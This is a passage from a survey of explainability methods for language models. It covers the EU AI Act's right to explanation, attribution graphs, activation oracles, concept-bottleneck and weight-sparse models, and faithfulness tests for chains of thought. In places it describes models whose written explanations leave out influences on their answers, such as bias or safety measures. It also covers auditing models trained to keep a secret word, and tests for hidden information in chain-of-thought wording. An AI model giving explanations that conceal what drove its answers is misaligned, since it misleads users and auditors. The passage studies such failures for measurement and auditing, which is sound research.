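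The third use is to present several perspectives. Different models, which Herrewijnen and colleagues call "advocates", supply arguments and counterarguments to people who must decide together. Moderators deciding whether a post is hateful might read one argument that it threatens a minority and another that the writer belongs to that minority and is joking. This could help if the group would otherwise consider only one reading. However, models trained on much the same text may produce the same few arguments in different words, so a group could mistake repetition for independent support.

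Each use needs its own test. For the first, Herrewijnen and colleagues would check whether non-experts interpret the technical output correctly and can tell when to ask for human review. For the second, they propose experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without explanations. For the third, they would examine transcripts to see whether the group considered more arguments and avoided reaching a conclusion too early. They have not run any of these tests, so "potentially" is an important qualifier in their claim.

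### When a correct argument is enough

Herrewijnen and colleagues state that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it. This is in tension with their view that decision-makers should treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. They consider the existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for self-explanations, so if the doctor had to wait for proof that the text reflected the model's reasoning, she could hardly ever use it.

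The statement is too strong, because a doctor who has checked an argument can act on it regardless of how the model reached its answer. If the swollen calf in the model's argument isn't real, she will find out when she examines the patient's leg.

Scientists can use explanations in a similar way. Calderon and Reichart mention research that examined a language model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a possible new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. They argue that a correlation is enough to generate a hypothesis if a controlled experiment will then test it.

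But this works only if the reader can check the argument. A doctor can judge whether a swollen calf suggests a clot, while the loan applicant probably can't judge whether her rent makes her likely to default. An argument can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the model might leave out that the patient had surgery last week. Asking for evidence on both sides reduces this risk, but the doctor still has to read the notes, which takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

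The argument must also be strong enough without the model's authority. If the evidence is finely balanced and the doctor orders the scan because the model is usually right, she is relying on the model rather than the argument.

Faithfulness matters whenever the question is about the model, as a developer's always is. A correct argument may mislead an auditor. Many loan files contain something that could justify a refusal, so a model that refuses people because of their address can often give a sound argument for refusing them on other grounds. The applicant also needs a faithful explanation, whether she wants to contest the refusal or improve her chances next time. A correct argument is enough for the loan officer only if he is prepared to make the decision himself.

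### The right to an explanation in Europe

If the bank operated in the European Union, the applicant might have a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

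The model's paragraph about missed payments and rent would not meet the first requirement. She can't learn from it whether a clerk reviewed the output or simply passed it on, and the model may not have that information. The paragraph probably fails the second requirement too, because it leaves out Elmfield. The wording seems to leave the bank some room to argue that the "main elements" are the reasons it adopted, whatever caused the model's output.

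Orgad and colleagues cite Article 86 as evidence that the Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems, which is slightly too broad. The article requires the organisation using the system to explain the decision and the system's part in it, which is less than an account of the network. It also doesn't require the bank to say what would get her application approved, so an explanation could comply with the law and still give her nothing to act on.

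She may not be able to rely fully on this right today. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed some provisions. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to apply already. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, and will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank might dispute whether its model is covered.

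### Explanation as a conversation

A single written explanation also depends on a guess about what its reader knows. The applicant may not understand "debt-to-income ratio", or may want to ask about a smaller loan. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that people learn about a model by talking to it over many turns. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer clarifications before the user asks. The user would gradually come to understand better how the model behaves.

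As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, an obvious difficulty with the proposal is that models often lack accurate information about why they behave as they do. A model that handles long documents badly may have no information about this weakness, so it can't warn anyone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the user and the model could investigate together. The user poses a changed version of a case, the model answers it, and both use the answer to revise their account of how the model behaves. This is more promising than asking the model for reasons, because the answer is itself an example of the model's behaviour. It only works if the model actually processes the new case, since a description of what it would do is another self-explanation.

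Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether a conversation has taught the user anything by asking her to predict the model's behaviour on new examples. This is the simulatability test applied to a dialogue instead of a paragraph. It would be harder to run, because each user asks different questions and gets different replies, which makes the results difficult to reproduce. The conversation also leaves no single document for others to inspect, though the model could write a summary at the end.

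Kim and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work if a model might be deceptive. For such cases they suggest that researchers question the model while altering its internal components, and compare its statements with the effects of the changes. Their examples are hypothetical, and they report no experiment with users.

### The score and the chatbot

Conversation may also be the wrong format for someone who has to act quickly. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that explainability is not a property of a model at all. It depends on what people can do with a system in the situation where they use it. They illustrate this with an invented clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic first uses a simple score:

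score = 1.0 × (abnormal heart trace) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

Patients who score 2 or more see the specialist. An abnormal trace adds 1 point, an age over 65 adds 0.5, and raised troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, adds 1. A nurse enters an abnormal trace and an age over 65, which gives 1.5. The blood test then shows raised troponin, and the score becomes 2.5. When a doctor asks why the patient now qualifies, the nurse replies that the trace is abnormal and the troponin is raised. She can leave out the patient's age because those two items already add up to 2.

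The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed from raised to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but it would still lean towards the specialist. The answer is fluent, but the staff have no fixed rule to check it against. When the nurse updates the troponin result, the recommendation and the reasons change in ways nobody could have worked out beforehand.

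Pafla and colleagues would reserve the word "explainable" for systems that give people dependable ways to probe, coordinate and correct what the system does. That is a demanding standard, and the example favours their view because they wrote the chatbot's evasive replies themselves. The score could also be clear without being good, since the staff can see that age counts for 0.5 but not whether it should.

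Even so, the doctor's question is a good practical test: can the user change one fact and rely on what the system shows her? Pafla and colleagues criticize only open-ended chat, and a bank could build something better around the same language model. It could give the applicant a form with her details filled in, let her change the loan to £8,000, and run the model several times in case its answers vary. She would learn how the model responds to her case without relying on its own explanation. If the form also let her change the district, she would find out about Elmfield within a minute.

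## The case for explaining or redesigning the model's internals

A form that lets the applicant change her district would show that Elmfield matters, but not how the network detects the district or whether deleting that field would solve the problem. The model might respond in the same way to a street name or a postcode. To find out, the developer has to study what the network computes between receiving the application and producing the word "refuse".

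The best argument for studying a model's internals is that every cause of its output must act through its computation, including causes that its written explanation omits. If Elmfield raised the probability of refusal, something in the network carried that influence, even if the explanation mentioned only missed payments.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training doesn't tie the wording of a model's explanation to the computation behind its answer. The explanation may happen to be faithful, but further training could change that without anyone noticing. They make the same criticism of most tools that analyse a finished model, and conclude that developers should build the explanation into the model. Other researchers think existing models can still be analysed, or that an ordinary program should do part of the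 reasoning.

### Scoring the words in a prompt

The computation needed for feature attribution grows quickly, as in the earlier example where twenty facts had a million combinations. *Integrated Gradients* needs less computation but requires access to the model's internals. A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can mislead. If the model is already almost certain to refuse, a tiny change to "Elmfield" hardly matters, even though removing the word would reverse the decision. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a blank input, moves towards the real one in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. Each step produces a gradient for every word at once, so fifty steps need about fifty runs however long the application is.

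In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP and a method based on attention weights, using a small model that labels film reviews. Integrated Gradients gave the most stable scores and picked out words such as "wonderful", while SHAP's scores varied with its settings. But Kancharla judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words seemed likely to matter, which is closer to measuring plausibility.

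Generated text adds another difficulty, because the output is a whole response and not one label. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) by how much it raises the probability of the response:

score = log [ *p*(response | full prompt) / *p*(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

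To treat a token as "unknown", they average the output's probability over every token that could have stood there, weighting each by the probability the model gives it based on the rest of the prompt. Suppose "Elmfield" is a single token, and the model gives it a 10% chance of filling the gap and other districts 90%. The probability of refusal is 0.9 with Elmfield and 0.2 with any other district, so the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The score is log(0.9 / 0.27), or about 1.2. A token that made no difference would score 0.

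This gives a principled definition of "removing" a word, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, computing the full sum for a 200-token application would take 20 million runs. The method also needs token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model on one's own computer but often hard to get from a commercial service. The score shows that "Elmfield" mattered but not what the network did with it, and Shilpika and colleagues make no claim about the model's decision process.

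### Tracing an answer through the network

*Attribution graphs* try to fill that gap. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the research behind the "36 + 59" case. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they describe the network's activity in terms of *features*, patterns that are easier to interpret and of which only a few are active at a time. The method has four steps:

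1. Train a replacement for part of the network, which uses features to reproduce that part's output as closely as possible.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Keep the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words, fixed as it was in the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
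4. Remove the weak links, group similar features by hand, and test the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a written claim by the model that it thought of Texas first, because the intervention could have failed.

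The graph is incomplete, though. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method does not fully explain the attention patterns it holds fixed, and warns that circuits found this way may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as the model's mechanism.

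### Turning activations into sentences

A developer who doesn't want to read a graph could ask another language model what the network's activity means. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions, in ordinary English, about activations, which are the numbers inside a network as it processes text. The developer could give such a model the activations at the end of the loan application and ask, "Which facts about the applicant do these contain?"

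Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles also worked on types of tasks outside their training, and matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. Some of these tests use a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The researchers know the word, so they can check the oracle's answer.

An oracle's answer looks just like a self-explanation, and a language model wrote it, so researchers need other reasons to trust it. One is that the oracle's input is a record of the computation, so they can swap in activations from another application and check that the answer changes. Another is that they can measure the oracle's accuracy on models with planted secrets before using it on one whose secrets they don't know.

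Neither makes the oracle reliable on every question. It learned to write from human text, so it can still fill in missing information with plausible details. Even an accurate answer shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Madsen and colleagues make the same point about probes, which can recover information that a model never uses. If the oracle outputs "the applicant lives in Elmfield", the developer still has to alter that part of the activations and see whether the refusal disappears. An oracle therefore seems best suited to suggesting what to test.

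### Letting a program compute the answer

Another approach makes one part of the model's reasoning explicit instead of trying to explain the whole model. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate a question into a program, and an ordinary solver then ran the program to get the answer. This resembles Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict design, except that anyone can check how the solver gets from the explanation to the answer.

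Suppose the applicant earns £2,100 a month, pays £950 in rent and can spend a fifth of what is left on repayments. The model writes:

```
income = 2100
rent = 950
left = income - rent
payment = 0.2 * left
```

The solver calculates 2,100 − 950 = 1,150, takes a fifth and returns £230. If the rent changes to £1,050, it returns £210, because this calculation is the only way it produces an answer.

But if the model had written `payment = 0.2 * income`, the solver would have returned £420 without raising an error. The program would show how the mistake produced the answer, but not why the model misread "what is left". Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step remains opaque.

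This matters more for the loan decision than for arithmetic. The model might write a rule that refuses anyone with two or more missed payments, and the solver would apply it correctly. But if the model writes that rule only for applicants from Elmfield and allows three missed payments elsewhere, the district still decides the outcome, and the program for an Elmfield applicant doesn't mention it. Many questions, such as whether a post is a joke, also have no agreed rule to translate into a program.

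### Training a model so that its explanations can be tested

Another problem with removing a word to test an explanation is that most language models have rarely seen text with missing words. If the answer changes, the cause may be the lost information or just the unfamiliar input. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, a 2024 paper by Andreas Madsen and colleagues, suggests designing models so that faithfulness is easy to measure. One way is to hide random words during training so that the model gets used to gaps. Researchers can then hide the words that an explanation ranks highest and compare the effect with hiding random words. This training makes the test fairer, though it doesn't make any explanation faithful.

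Madsen later worked on Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs that takes the idea further. Steerling is a *diffusion* language model, trained throughout by filling in hidden words. It also has a *concept module* between the main network and the output. The module rewrites the network's final internal state as a sum of concepts, and only that sum determines the next word. The company built a library of more than 33,000 named topics and styles to serve as the concepts, and used a program to label the training text with them.

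Because the last step is a sum, anyone can split the score of an output word exactly. In an invented case, the score of "refuse" is 4.0:

| Source of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Named concept "payment history" | 1.6 |
| Named concept "household budgets" | 0.4 |
| Concepts the model formed itself, without names | 1.5 |
| Remainder outside all concepts | 0.5 |

In the invented case, the concept module accounts for 3.5 of the 4.0, or 87.5%, which is close to Steerling's measured average of 87.6%. The measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a high percentage doesn't mean that named concepts explain most of the score; here they explain only half of it.

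The split also doesn't explain why "payment history" was active. The main network determines that, and it is as opaque as any other. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, and "payment history" could encode the district in the same way. They added training objectives to discourage this, but state that these guarantee answers to particular questions, not an understanding of every component.

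Their most important claim is that the module reduces capability only slightly. They trained small models with and without it at several levels of compute, and found a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. Steerling itself came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

That is encouraging but inconclusive. The open models differ from Steerling in data and design as well as compute, so the comparison can't isolate how much the module reduces performance. The paired small models can isolate this, but each curve is fitted to only four levels of compute. In the smallest models, the module made up about 89% of all parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling, which distorts the trend. The fitted curves even imply, with wide margins of error, that models with the module would eventually outperform those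 without it. Removing the remainder, so that everything passed through the concepts, lowered capability so much that the company put the remainder back.

### Forcing most connections to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the whole network sparse. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron is less able to take part in many unrelated computations.

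For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance on the task. The remaining part is the *circuit* for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. As a check, the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, and the model could still do the task. Performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit.

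One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has nine connections. An early layer contains one neuron that responds to any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark closes the string.

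A more impressive result came from another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and both the model and similarly capable ordinary models made it. Nobody had observed the mistake before the prediction, and Mayne and colleagues want explanations to predict such unobserved behaviour.

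Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. That could help to automate the interpretation, but it wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train the models.

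### Coverage, cost and readability

Each of these methods explains only part of the model. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, Lyu and colleagues' solver starts after the translation, and Steerling's concepts come after the main network. The best defense is that the gaps are at least in known places. Steerling quantifies its unexplained remainder, whereas a paragraph about missed payments gives no sign that anything is missing. But a known gap can still contain the cause that matters, and in the loan example Elmfield's influence could lie in any of these gaps.

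To limit the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest studying sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger ordinary models use similar circuits. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on colons in code, worked less well. They propose building such a bridge only for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. This seems a better use of the method than trying to explain a frontier model completely, though nobody has yet shown that a circuit for deception would be as simple as one for quotation marks.

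Herrewijnen and colleagues' complaint that only experts can read mechanistic results is partly out of date. Anyone can read an oracle's sentences. Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise their concepts. Participants saw words characteristic of a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. But a readable label isn't enough to make an explanation useful, since the applicant who learns that "payment history" contributed 1.6 still doesn't know what to do next.

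### Disappointing results, and a call for foundations

Researchers who understand a model's features should be able to use them to control it, but simpler methods often did better in the benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites studies that found this problem with *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start produces different features, and that randomised autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some tests.

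Defenders of redesign can reply that these failures support their case, since an autoencoder has to infer features the model never learned to use separately. But Steerling also struggled at first, doing worse overall than prompting. On 72 random concepts, pushing the model through its own concept directions expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing was worse (0.97 against 1.59 for quality). Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model not having been trained with such pushes, which they added to a later training phase. If they are right, building a concept into the model's computation is not enough to make it a good control.

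Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field keeps getting such results because it invents methods before deciding what they are for. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 88%, so the figures are approximate, but the imbalance is probably real.

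They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. 44% said the methods had helped significantly, but 44% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and users who can't check an explanation can't easily judge whether it helped.

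Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put four things first:

- a definition of what is being explained, and for whom
- the properties the explanation must have
- tests of those properties and of its value in a real task
- a way for someone to act on the result

In their view, faithfulness is usually necessary but not enough. For example, a heat map may correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram but not help a radiologist who has already seen it.

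Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research can't defend itself by pointing to deep learning, which advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They say deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because everyone could see accuracy improve, whereas explanation research has none. This argument is persuasive for methods that promise to help users, but less so for the bracket circuit, which yielded a prediction that could have turned out wrong. They exempt research whose main aim is to understand how models work, so their criticism would largely not apply to the work of Gao and colleagues. It would apply to a bank that gave its loan officers concept scores without first testing whether their decisions improved.

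## Do faithfulness tests measure faithfulness?

Faithfulness tests are the closest thing the field has to the measure of progress that Moshkovitz and colleagues want. But nobody has an independent record of why a model gave an answer, so researchers have to measure something they can observe, such as whether the explanation mentions a word that changed the answer. Tests that rely on different observations often disagree about the same model.

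### Insert a word and look for it in the explanation

In the *counterfactual test* from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023), researchers add a word or short phrase to the input and run the model again. If the answer changes, the addition affected it, so the explanation of the new answer should mention the addition.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, on e-SNLI. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and a person in a red coat entering a building. The hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. The model gives "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, with the explanation that the man could be sweeping inside. When "greyish" is inserted before "building", the model gives "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, with the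 explanation that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors. The second explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "greyish".

The failure shows that the explanation left out something that reversed the answer, but not that the explanation is false. The extra word might have made the model give more weight to the sweeping. The explanation would then give the right reason and omit only what triggered it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare, and argue that an explanation should point to the edit anyway. That seems right for "Elmfield", because an applicant needs to know about it, but less obviously right for "greyish".

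Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint experiments overstate unfaithfulness by treating an omission as a falsehood. Their objection applies here too. Barez and colleagues mention it but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a risk.

Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to small systems built on T5. In the worst case on e-SNLI, they found an insertion that changed the answer for 67% of items. The explanation did not mention the insertion in 55% of those, or 37% of all items. On CoS-E, the highest figure was 59% of all items. The researchers tried only a few words at four positions in each text and note that trying more could reveal more failures, so the share of unfaithful explanations could be higher than these figures.

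Another test turns the explanation into a new input. One system labelled a pair "neutral" because "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it answered "entailment". The system contradicted its own stated reason, which is harder to excuse than an omission. However, the test needs explanations that follow a template, and it worked on fewer than half of the e-SNLI items.

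### Why mentioning the word is not enough

Passing the counterfactual test can be weak evidence that a model's explanations are faithful. *The Probabilities Also Matter* points out that a model could pass every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since the explanation would always contain the inserted word. The test also ignores how much an edit changes an answer's probability. A change from 49% to 51% counts, but one from 1% to 49% doesn't.

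To fix this, the paper measures how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities, taking half the sum of the absolute changes. For "greyish", the shift is 0.94. The score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. A model scores well if its explanations mention influential words more often than others, and it gets no credit for mentioning every inserted word.

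Measuring the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation changed the result for Llama 2 70B. When the model explained its answers afterwards, it omitted 24% of the inserted words that had changed an answer on ECQA and 29% on e-SNLI, so its ECQA explanations looked slightly more faithful. But those explanations repeat much of the question and mention most inserted words, whether or not they affected the answer. The correlation was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI.

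Correlation also has a weakness, because it drops when few insertions change the answer, and random words rarely do. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that change an answer and 20% of those that don't. The correlation is 0.60 if half of all insertions change the answer but only 0.17 if 1.4% do, although the explanations are just as informative. Brief explanations therefore tend to score better, since they mention fewer unimportant words.

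Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of various lengths and plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant words mentioned. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information about which words are important and 1 if they identify the important words perfectly, however rare those words are.

A faithfulness score can hide failure if its denominator is poorly chosen. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) warns about scores that count unmentioned changes as a share of all items. Suppose 14 of 1,000 edits change a model's answer and the model mentions none of the 14. It would still score 0.986 (1 − 14/1,000). The study therefore also reports the mention rate among the answers that changed, which would be zero here. If Mayne and colleagues are right that such tests become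 less informative as models improve, the choice of denominator will matter even more.

### Change a whole concept

People usually want to know whether a concept such as age, experience or income mattered, rather than a single word like "greyish". In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore edit whole concepts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but none mentioned gender.

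The method compares two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The *causal effect* is how much the distribution of answers shifts when a helper model rewrites the question with another value for that concept. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. For the swap of sexes, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is how often the explanations indicate that the concept mattered. For gender it is 0.

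Faithfulness is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between how much each concept influences the model's answer and how often the model cites it in its explanations. A model scores well if it cites influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

Running every version of every question many times takes a lot of computation, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information between questions. It assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset. That is reasonable for a general gender bias, but could mislead in the bank's case. If Elmfield is the only district that affects the bank's model, pooling it with the others would make its effect look smaller than it is.

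These results are more useful than a single score because they show which concepts the explanations leave out. Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, as earlier work had found. All three models' explanations hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered. Siegel and colleagues describe similar work on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, which found unmentioned influences such as race, religion and how formally the text was written.

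### Cut, corrupt or reword the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can edit the chain instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. They made four kinds of change:

- cutting the chain off after each sentence and requesting the answer early
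- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there
- rewording the chain
- replacing it with rows of dots

In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its chain of thought to 20%, the model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written steps clearly affected that answer.

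On other tasks they hardly mattered. In the table, a score of 0 means the change never altered the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the chain.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
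| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

A high score on a faithfulness test shows that the answer depends on the chain of thought, but not that the chain of thought improves accuracy. Answers on LogiQA depended on the chain of thought more than answers on any other task except algebra, yet using it raised LogiQA accuracy by only one point.

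A low score means the model would probably have given the same answer anyway. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning *post hoc* but do not equate this with unfaithfulness. A model can reach an answer without its chain and still describe its reasons correctly. It may also ignore a planted mistake because the question gives the correct figure, as a user would want.

Lanham and colleagues used the dots and the rewording to try to rule out two other explanations for the chain's benefits. Dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computation alone could not account for the gains in this model. Rewording the chain made little difference, which suggests that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

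Another limitation of deleting a sentence is that the model can still work out its content internally. Tutek and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by adjusting the model's weights so that it unlearns the content of a step, then checking whether its answer changes. Suppose a chain of reasoning says that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. If the model no longer answers "Austin" after unlearning the first fact, it probably relied on that fact. But unlearning can also damage related knowledge, so researchers have to check that the model still answers other questions normally.

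### Compare what the answer and the explanation depend on

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) presents CC-SHAP, a measure that needs no special edits to the question. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, then does the same for each token of the explanation and averages the results across tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores and ranges from −1 to 1.

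In the loan example, the refusal had scores of 0.65 for Elmfield, 0.15 for the missed payments and 0 for the rent. Suppose the bank's paragraph depends on the missed payments (0.6) and the rent (0.4) but not on Elmfield. The similarity is then 0.09 / (0.667 × 0.721), or about 0.19. The low score indicates that the refusal and the paragraph depended mostly on different parts of the application.

A high CC-SHAP score is less informative, because CC-SHAP compares influences on the text and doesn't check what the text states. If the word "Elmfield" leads the model to write about rent, the paragraph will depend heavily on that word too. The influence scores will then match almost perfectly, even though the applicant reads a paragraph about rent.

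Parcalabescu and Frank ran the method on 11 open models. The assistant versions usually scored higher than their base versions, but even the better scores were low. On e-SNLI, for example, Mistral 7B scored −0.08 in its base version and 0.18 in its assistant version. The method took about four minutes per example and, like Shilpika and colleagues' scores, needs token probabilities.

### Ask the model for an edit that would change its answer

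The remaining approach has the model predict its own behaviour. Andreas Madsen, Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy used it in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*. The model labels a text, edits it so that the label should change, and labels the edited text in a fresh conversation. If the label doesn't change, the model's prediction was wrong. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* that the results depended heavily on both the model and the dataset.

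Randl and colleagues ran a similar test on three small models. In one example, a film reviewer complained that there were only hints that the film "could be a blast". Llama 3 8B classified the review as negative. When asked for a version that would reverse this classification, it replaced the complaint with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Randl and colleagues conclude that such edits can be highly faithful, but that someone has to check each one, which takes only one more run of the model.

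In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues looked more closely at model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and a yes/no version of e-SNLI. They used three prompts and always took the model's most likely output to keep chance from affecting the results. The table shows how often the edit changed the label with the simplest prompt.

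| Model | Film reviews (%) | e-SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 |

Across all combinations of model, dataset and prompt, model size and success rate had a rank correlation of 0.87. After controlling for dataset, model family and prompt, each doubling in size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. Larger models also focused their edits more on the words people had marked as evidence (a correlation of 0.78).

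The 12 points are an average, and the gains shrink as models grow. Llama's success on film reviews rose by 41 points between 1B and 3B, but by only 2.5 between 8B and 70B, about three doublings in size. Kalyvas and colleagues call these statistics descriptive because many of the combinations share the same models and datasets.

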